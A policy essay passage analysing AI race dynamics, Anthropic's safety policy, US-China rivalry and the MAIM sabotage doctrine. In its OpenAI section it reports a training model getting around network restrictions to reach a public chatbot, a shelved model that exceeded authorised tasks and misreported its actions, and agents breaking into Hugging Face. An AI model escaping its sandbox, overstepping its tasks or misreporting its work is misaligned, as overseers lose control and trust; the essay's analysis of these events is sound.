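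*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic will now adopt some stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This is close to the formula *D*/*e*, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. One protection that became an industry-wide recommendation is the fourth level of the five-level security scale, which would protect models against theft by states. If competition delays that protection, a rival state can steal models more easily, which is likely to shorten any lead.

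But the new policy did not weaken Anthropic's existing safeguards. The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. Its first version allowed exceptions in an "extreme emergency", and its second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely ever to pause. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The February change shows that the company expected competition to make the drawbacks of a unilateral pause outweigh the benefits, but not that competition had already made its models less safe.

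The model also only partly supports the argument that a pause by one developer would make the world less safe. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, if the leader binds itself to a safety level of 0.3, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80% to about 90%. But if the leader binds itself to 0.5, it slows down so much that the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls to about 70%.

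The leader would still be worse off, because it would lose the race to a rival whose success it would consider a disaster. The improvement also depends on the follower wanting to be careful once it has the time, and on no third team being close behind. Anthropic has several competitors and expects some of them to be careless, so its fear is reasonable.

### OpenAI's pause and the shelved model

OpenAI's conduct that autumn seems at first to contradict the model. On 20 September, a research model in training that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and other work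 in which those models used tools. It resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI also said that it had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had gone beyond its authorised tasks and had not always disclosed its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." Mint describes the trade-off as being between making the model persist with difficult tasks and making sure that it did nothing unsafe or unauthorised.

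Neither decision set OpenAI back much in the race. Training resumed within 11 days of the incident. The company had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range the week before it shelved Astra, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The mathematical model allows for restraint on this scale, since a developer with any lead can take some precautions.

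OpenAI also had reasons to hold Astra back that the 2013 model leaves out. An assistant that misreports what it has done is a poor product, and OpenAI had been under scrutiny since July, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Some race models include this kind of risk to the company itself. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to compare people with language models, a company advances 1.5 steps a round if it develops unsafely and 1 step if it develops safely. Each unsafe round adds to the risk that the company will lose all its winnings at the end, while its rival keeps its own. A company facing such a risk has a selfish reason to be careful, but less reason to guard against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

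A later decision by Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that on 30 November, nine months after withdrawing its pledge, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. By then Anthropic had some reason to expect restraint from others, because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had joined its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in calling for a slower pace. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, such expectations alone can change what companies do.

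However, a company can stop releasing models without slowing its research. If it did, the gap between its public and private models would grow, and rivals would find it harder to tell whether it was holding back. Outside evaluators could reduce that problem, and Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some. He still rejects a pause in development itself, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

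Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", which works against the effect in the model. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. If he is right, precautions can help a company compete, while in the 2013 model they only slow it down. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

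### Companies, states and regulators

In its February policy, Anthropic blames "other AI developers" without distinguishing American companies from Chinese ones. The policy is therefore evidence that competition between developers weakens safety commitments, but not that rivalry between states does.

The model gives one reason why rivalry between states might be worse than rivalry between companies. A company that loses to a competitor loses revenue, and perhaps its independence, but its staff and owners can live well in a world where the competitor's AI works. Its enmity might be 0.1, so a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. A government that regards defeat as the end of the nation has an enmity close to 1. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so its enmity is exactly 1. People who persuade a government that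 losing would be that bad may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if they only want to win it. But there are more companies than great powers near the front, and their leads may be shorter. The model can't show which effect is larger.

The model also leaves out regulation, which is easy to add. Suppose the law requires both teams to keep their safety level at 0.5 or higher. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can now choose 0.7 and still finish first, because the follower may not go below 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 30%, even if the teams feel the same way about each other as before. The leader ends up safer than the law requires because it no longer has to guard against a rival that takes no precautions. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases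 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

No regulator or court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so it has to serve both sides' interests. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

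## Whether rivalry between the United States and China drives AI development

A pact between Washington and Beijing can slow AI only as much as their rivalry speeds it up. American politicians of both parties talk as if the rivalry speeds it up a great deal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Politicians can say such things without acting on them, so what the two governments have ordered and paid for is better evidence.

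### American plans and orders

The boldest proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress but cannot fund or order projects itself. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the top one of the Commission's 32 recommendations in November 2024 was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission stressed partnerships with private companies but did not specify how to invest the money. Two months later, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea had not yet had much influence on American military and industrial policy. The dominant view in Washington was still that the country should keep a general lead in technology.

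The Trump administration's official AI policy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, has the words "Winning the Race" in its title. The House Republican Policy Committee summarises its aims as faster innovation, more American infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists its main measures as removing regulatory barriers, speeding up infrastructure projects, discouraging states from regulating AI, and having government agencies, especially the Defense Department, buy AI faster. Apart from the purchasing, these measures need little public money and mostly remove obstacles to what companies already wanted to build.

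The Genesis Mission looks more like a national programme. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which starts from the premise that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The order requires the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and datasets. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a closed loop in which AI also automates experiments. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, the priorities are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.

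The mission is mainly a plan to use AI in science. Better semiconductors would help developers build more capable AI, but the mission's other fields have little to do with a race to superintelligence. The administration presents the mission as comparable in scale to the Manhattan Project, but LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the order as an organisational and planning framework, which leaves the Energy Department to assemble the resources.

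By the end of 2025, Washington had a policy of removing obstacles to AI development and a programme for using AI in laboratories, but no project of its own to build AGI. Some of its other decisions fit badly with a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, and that in early 2025 it dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI, as part of a cost-cutting drive that targeted recent hires across the government.

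The Biden and Trump administrations drew different conclusions from the rivalry with China. Biden's senior staff told Axios in January 2025 that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning the AI race, yet Biden also ordered AI companies to report on safety. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts that Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office. Trump's advisers disagree about what the race is for. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". People who believe in a race with China can evidently favor more regulation or less, and expect AGI soon or not at all.

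### China's aims

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. China's later plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The most comprehensive of them, the AI+ Initiative, is meant to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and ease the country's demographic problems. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions general artificial intelligence but says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it. The government's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. A serious state project to build AGI would require central control of the country's computing power, which Beijing has not established.

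The best-known case that the race is imaginary is "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They too see no sign that China is racing, "at any rate in public". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same argument and adds that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

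These sources are less independent than they look. Rendall and his co-authors rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh for much of their account, and the Transformer article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Public plans also don't rule out a secret programme, although one would need a great many chips.

There is some evidence that rivalry does drive AI development. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In October 2025, NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, which suggests that the government regards their knowledge as a strategic asset. In a June 2026 working paper, Ferguson treats the contest between the superpowers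 as a real race that only money and physical limits restrain.

China may also be holding back because it lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of data and mid-level talent. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they would be unwise to put all their resources into scale. If that is the reason, a better supply of chips could change their behaviour without any change in Beijing's aims. Some Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. American observers who measure China's progress by its data centres might overlook a serious effort of that kind.

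Still, China looks more like a government that wants to lead in using AI, with a few companies that want more, than like a state racing to superintelligence. That aim is not necessarily peaceful, since armies can use AI too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones and exchanges battlefield lessons with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russia's Lancet drones use small Nvidia computers to recognise targets as they close in, and a Ukrainian system called Avengers picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone footage. Neither system needs anything close to AGI, so the United States and China could compete hard over this kind of military AI even if neither government ever tried to build superintelligence.

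### Who is paying

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan a combined $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The public sums identified are far smaller. The table compares several other figures with that total, but they cover different years and count different things, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Spending | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
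| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon AI research and development, fiscal 2020 (Bloomberg Government estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| Pentagon's AI budget request, 2024 | $1.8 billion | 0.2% |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, in total | $13 billion | 1.8% |
| Zhipu AI's funding rounds and stock market flotation, in total | about $2 billion | 0.3% |
| Investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion | 19% |

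The Pentagon probably spends more now than these old figures suggest, since it adopted a new AI strategy in January 2026. Intelligence agencies may spend more in secret. But even if the Pentagon's AI research budget had grown tenfold since 2020, to $50 billion, it would be only 7% of what the four companies planned to spend. Not all of the companies' spending goes to AI, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

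The Bank of China's pledge is the only sum from a state institution large enough to compare with the American companies' total, and it would be about a fifth of that total if the bank invested it all in a single year. Because a bank expects its money back, the pledge is closer to industrial policy than to a weapons programme. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company had a $249 million deal with the Defense Department and stood to gain if Congress believed him. His comparison can't have included private investment on the present scale.

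The four companies might still spend their own money because they fear losing customers to Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. But that would be commercial competition, and a settlement between the two governments would not end it.

### Whether the competition is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, tested the term "arms race" against a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength are in an arms race when each sets its defence policy largely in response to the other and they increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time. Military budgets normally grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. The growth must also come from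 the rivalry rather than from domestic forces.

The United States and China arguably meet the conditions about strength and interdependence, but Scharre found that AI does not meet the one on spending. The $5 billion in the table was about 0.7% of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion, so doubling it in one year would have raised total military spending by only 0.7%. For AI alone to raise the total by 10%, AI spending would have had to grow by $70 billion, to 15 times its level. More recently, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the organisation that learns to use the technology best will win.

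The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year, faster than any rate in Wallace's definition of an arms race. But Wallace measured whole military budgets, because spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base. By growth rate alone, the four companies' capital spending looks far more like an arms race than anything in the Pentagon's budget. It still doesn't meet the definition, because the companies are not states and little of the money buys weapons.

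Scharre also objects that AI is not a weapon anyone can count. He compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed war along with everything else. This makes "arms race" a poor description, but it doesn't make the competition safer. Rendall and colleagues argue that because AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, two governments may disagree widely about who is stronger. Each could then enter a war expecting to win. Counting missiles can eventually correct such mistakes, as it did with the missile gap.

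The test also misses some of what militaries gain from AI, because it measures rivalry by defence budgets. A military that buys access to a commercial model benefits from billions of dollars that never appeared in any defence budget. The Pentagon could therefore gain a great deal from AI while its AI spending stayed near 1%. The low figure is good evidence that states are not funding the race, but weaker evidence that they are not competing.

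Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous. He calls it a security dilemma and expects that fear of a rival could lead armed forces to skip tests. His example of the danger is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. The programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed the haste on a funding deadline. A military can evidently cut corners on safety without pressure from a foreign rival, as Uber's engineers did.

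### Whether arms races lead to war

Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2011 study by the political scientists Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, who found that arms races are associated with a much higher probability of war when they occur within an existing rivalry. Kempkey and her colleagues note that competition over AI is part of such a rivalry, between the United States and China, and that the historical record is least reassuring in these cases.

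Scharre objects that competition in AI is not an arms race. If he is right, the correlation that Rider and his colleagues found between arms races and war does not apply to AI directly, though it may still apply to the wider military build-up of which AI is a part. The correlation is hard to interpret in any case, because governments arm faster when they expect to fight, so some of the wars might have happened without an arms race. The study's main lesson is about rivalry, since two countries with no quarrel can modernise their forces side by side for decades without going to war, as many allies do.

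If AI favours the attacker, each side fears that waiting will give the other the advantage. The war in Ukraine is arguably evidence that AI favours the defender, because cheap drones and sensors have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured assaults. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that wars like this one are likely to intensify the great powers' competition over AI, but that the resulting increase in the risk of war between them is uncertain and possibly modest. This gives some support to the claim that military rivalry could lead to an AI catastrophe through war, though much less than the phrase "arms race" suggests.

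### What would slow down without the rivalry

Without the rivalry, commercial competition and investment in AI would continue much as before. Some military contracts might shrink, such as Palantir's, which Transformer puts at up to $10 billion. But many of these contracts are for using AI that others have developed, and $10 billion is less than 2% of the four companies' capital spending in one year.

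The effect of rivalry on permits is harder to judge. Ferguson believes that only money and physical limits restrain the race. If so, a government that speeds up approval of power stations and data centres removes one of the two restraints. The administration justifies faster approval by the need to beat China. The same argument helps to counter local opposition. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, a lobby group with funding from Meta, has claimed that China is using propaganda to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Without the rivalry, opponents of a new data centre would probably get a better hearing, but a president who wanted economic growth would still have reason to approve most projects.

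The rivalry also works to slow AI development, because the United States restricts chip exports to hold China back. If the rivalry ended, the reason for these controls would disappear, and Chinese development could speed up.

The rivalry seems to matter most in regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test the safety of powerful models before release. Andreessen's firm paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an "open secret" in Washington to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

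Companies used the argument well before the present race began. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, and warned that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

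People who profit from a warning can still be right, so none of this shows that the fear is false. Nor does it show that the warning decides the outcome. Kelly objects to state laws because they would slow American innovation and because they would help China, and only the second objection depends on rivalry. Without a Chinese rival, companies would still oppose rules that cost them money, but they would lose an argument that persuades both Republicans and Democrats. That argument does not persuade everyone to give up on regulation, as Biden's reporting requirements show.

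State rivalry probably causes a small part of the current speed of AI development and a larger part of the current lack of rules. That lack of rules can be dangerous even if China is not racing. In the two-team model, a legal minimum for safety made disaster much less likely even though the teams stayed just as hostile. If fear of China prevents such a law, then the rivalry, judged by what would change without it, is responsible for the added risk, even though both teams are American companies. But if companies could have blocked the law without mentioning China, commercial competition is responsible. The evidence supports something between these two cases, and nobody has measured how many votes the argument about China changes.

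The claim that China is racing could also be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues think Beijing may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already does. American talk of a race also affects politics within China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

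## Sabotage and preventive war in the Superintelligence Strategy

A government that believes its rival is racing for dominance can join the race or try to sabotage the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a doctrine on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this doctrine, any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has less reason to try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

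Rivals have two reasons to fear such a project. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may be able to dominate everyone else. If the state loses control, the AI threatens everyone, including the state's own allies. Promises would not ease these fears much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the doctrine, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

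### The ladder from espionage to missiles

The saboteur would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones only if the project continued:

1. Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. Covert sabotage spoils its work, for example by degrading a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
5. Wider hostilities threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

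Oscar Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds grimmer possibilities. A state might pay local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It might also assassinate leading researchers, or explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across a continent. He thinks the more extreme actions are less likely.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat to deter because large AI projects are expensive and hard to protect. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Laboratories' security is weak, as Aschenbrenner also complains, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending everything would take time and money away from research. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is mainly that the project will fail. Deterrence by punishment,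 such as the threat of nuclear retaliation, is meant to convince a state that it would regret its action even if it succeeded.

If the doctrine worked, rivalry would slow AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that mutual deterrence holds back both sides, whereas each side in a race tries to slow only its opponent. This complicates counting by removal, because a world without rival states would also have no one to stop a reckless superintelligence project by force. Ending the rivalry might therefore add some loss-of-control risk as well as remove some.

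### Why a promise may not prevent an attack

The obvious danger of sabotage is that it leads to war. A preventive war is an attack that a state makes now because it expects to be much weaker later. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. But a rising state cannot commit itself to not using its later strength, so its rival may refuse a settlement that looks generous today.

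Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and one is about to pull far ahead in AI. The other has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 from the fighting either way, so war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to it. Once the leader has pulled ahead, the other state's chance of winning falls to 5%, and war would be worth 5 − 20 = −15. It could then no longer credibly threaten war, so it could extract nothing. If peace until then yields it at most 10, it does better to attack now.

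If the leader would also lose 20 by going to war, any permanent split that gave the weaker state between 30 and 70 would be better for both than war. The leader could sincerely offer 40, but nobody could later force it to honor the offer. The deal that Aschenbrenner would offer China has the same weakness. Delaney considers a technical remedy, in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor AI without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. China would also need a way to verify the safeguard.

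Nuclear weapons can make attacking worse than waiting. If the attacker is certain of nuclear retaliation and values the damage at 500, war is worth 50 − 500 = −450, so it accepts the 10 from waiting. Even a small chance of retaliation can deter it. With these numbers, attacking is better than waiting only if the attacker puts that chance below 8%.

That result assumes that domination is worth zero to the weaker state, so it gets nothing but suffers no further harm. If its leaders instead think domination is as bad as a nuclear attack, they value it at −500. Waiting is then worth 10 − 500 = −490, while a war that they have a 50% chance of losing is worth 30 − 250 = −220 before any retaliation. They would attack if they put the chance of retaliation below about 56%. As in the 2013 race model, a government that sees defeat as the end of the nation will accept far more danger.

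With the original numbers, sabotage is an attractive compromise only if the saboteur is confident that it will stay limited. Suppose sabotage reduces the weaker state's payoff by 5 and has an even chance of preserving today's balance, in which that state can bargain for 30. Its expected payoff is then half of 30 plus half of 10, minus 5, which is 15, compared with 10 from waiting. A 1% risk of nuclear retaliation would subtract another 5, making sabotage no better than waiting.

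### Whether anyone can see the red line

Deterrence usually requires a red line, an act that both sides know will bring a response. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming and knows who launched it. But AI improves gradually, and a government that could watch a rival's data centres might still misjudge what the models inside could do. In future, developers might also spread training across many sites or hide it underground.

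Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A rival might not notice a fast recursion in time, and if AI took over research gradually, no single step would seem to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do.

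Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. The comparison is weakened by the fact that everyone would notice if the grid collapsed, while an AI company can automate a little more of its research every week without anyone outside noticing.

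Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something that it needs inspections to detect. A state could instead threaten a rival for refusing inspections, since a refusal is easy to see, but it might then be threatening a harmless project. Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, although he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

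AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states will find it harder to watch each other's progress than the doctrine assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are partly right, since rivals would fear each other's projects even without a doctrine. But misreading a project is more dangerous when governments have a doctrine of attacking those that look threatening.

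In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes an earlier essay he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also sees the danger in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten that period. A successful MAIM regime would lengthen it, which is a serious drawback if she is right.

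### Whether sabotage works

A single act of sabotage would probably delay a large AI project rather than end it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would have a good chance of noticing interference, and they could go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI's Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Computers for AI may be harder to disable, because they vary in design and belong to different organisations. In the war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them, though he admits that the sample is small.

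Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. That is much easier than destroying a superpower's whole AI industry, and Iran was not trying to stop a superintelligence project.

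Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and sabotage alone can do nothing worse to it. If sabotage has a 90% chance of success, a state that carries on still has a 10% chance of getting superintelligence, compared with none if it stops. The only reasons to stop are the money it would waste and the risk of a wider conflict.

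Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the doctrine would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others how dangerous its intentions were. Slowing and exposing such a state is a more modest aim than preventing superintelligence. Delaney also points out that sabotage can damage trust in a model as well as the model itself. If China planted a hidden flaw in an American model, or just claimed to have, the United States might not dare to use the model for military purposes.

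Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney's list of what supporters of MAIM might recommend includes building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not aiming for the highest level on the five-level security scale. But a laboratory that stays open to Chinese hackers is also easier for criminals and terrorists to steal from, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

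### Whether the threat is believable

A saboteur must also consider how its victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Washington could encourage that choice by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and concealing how far its AI has progressed. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

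They also list attribution as a weakness, since a state that can't tell who attacked it can't retaliate against the right country. Handrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The saboteur disrupts a project before it succeeds, and the prospect of losing the project deters the state building it, whoever the saboteur is. This answers most of the objection, but anonymity could still be dangerous if the United States blamed China for sabotage by Russia.

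Delaney estimates the probability that MAIM will describe events accurately, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives his overall estimate of about 25%.

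The same figures give a chance of about 17% that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). In some of these cases the American programme would simply continue under attack, but others would be the wars that the doctrine's critics fear. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the doctrine is only about one and a half times as likely to succeed as to end with one nuclear power openly defying another.

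### Taiwan's chip plants

China could also obstruct American AI without attacking the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. China could do this by blockading Taiwan or attacking the factories.

An attack on Taiwan's chip plants would work best early, because chips already in American data centres would keep running. China would therefore have to act well before an American project was close to superintelligence, when it would also know less about whether the project was a threat. By attacking, China would lose trade and perhaps part of its own chip supply. If the United States built enough plants at home, China would gain less by attacking Taiwan's, but Americans might also see less reason to defend the island.

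Deterrence is easier over Taiwan than over AI in one respect, because an invasion fleet is easy to recognise. MIRI's essay uses Taiwan as a textbook case. The United States does not say exactly how it would respond, but its implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack. The threat includes military intervention and severe economic damage. China could still approach the line in small steps, for instance by stopping and searching ships.

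A war over Taiwan could also lead to attacks on AI infrastructure. Delaney observes that such attacks in the United States would seem less outlandish if it were already fighting China. But China claimed Taiwan long before the AI competition began, so a war there would support the war version of the claim only to the extent that AI had made it more likely or more destructive.

### How likely a preventive war is

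*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines the political conditions for a preventive war over AGI and finds such a war unlikely in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting a monopoly.

The invented example suggests why. A state that wants to stop a rival's project has to attack an opponent that is still its equal, and can expect 30 from the war. A state that already has AGI might have a 95% chance of winning, so war would be worth 95 − 20 = 75 to it. After its rival had caught up, it could not bargain for more than 70. On these numbers the leading country has the stronger incentive to attack, which counts against the view that an American lead would keep the peace. It is some reassurance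 that the United States, the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949, did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. The calculation also assumes that the leader's AI would protect it from nuclear retaliation, which Fearon gives good reasons to doubt.

Karl Mueller argues, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that what leaders believe about AI may matter more than what it can do. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, which Clark (2025) draws from the RAND paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but most people would think it crazy not to tell them. *Superintelligence Strategy* faces the same difficulty, because the threats it relies on are credible only if governments believe that a rival's superintelligence would endanger their survival.

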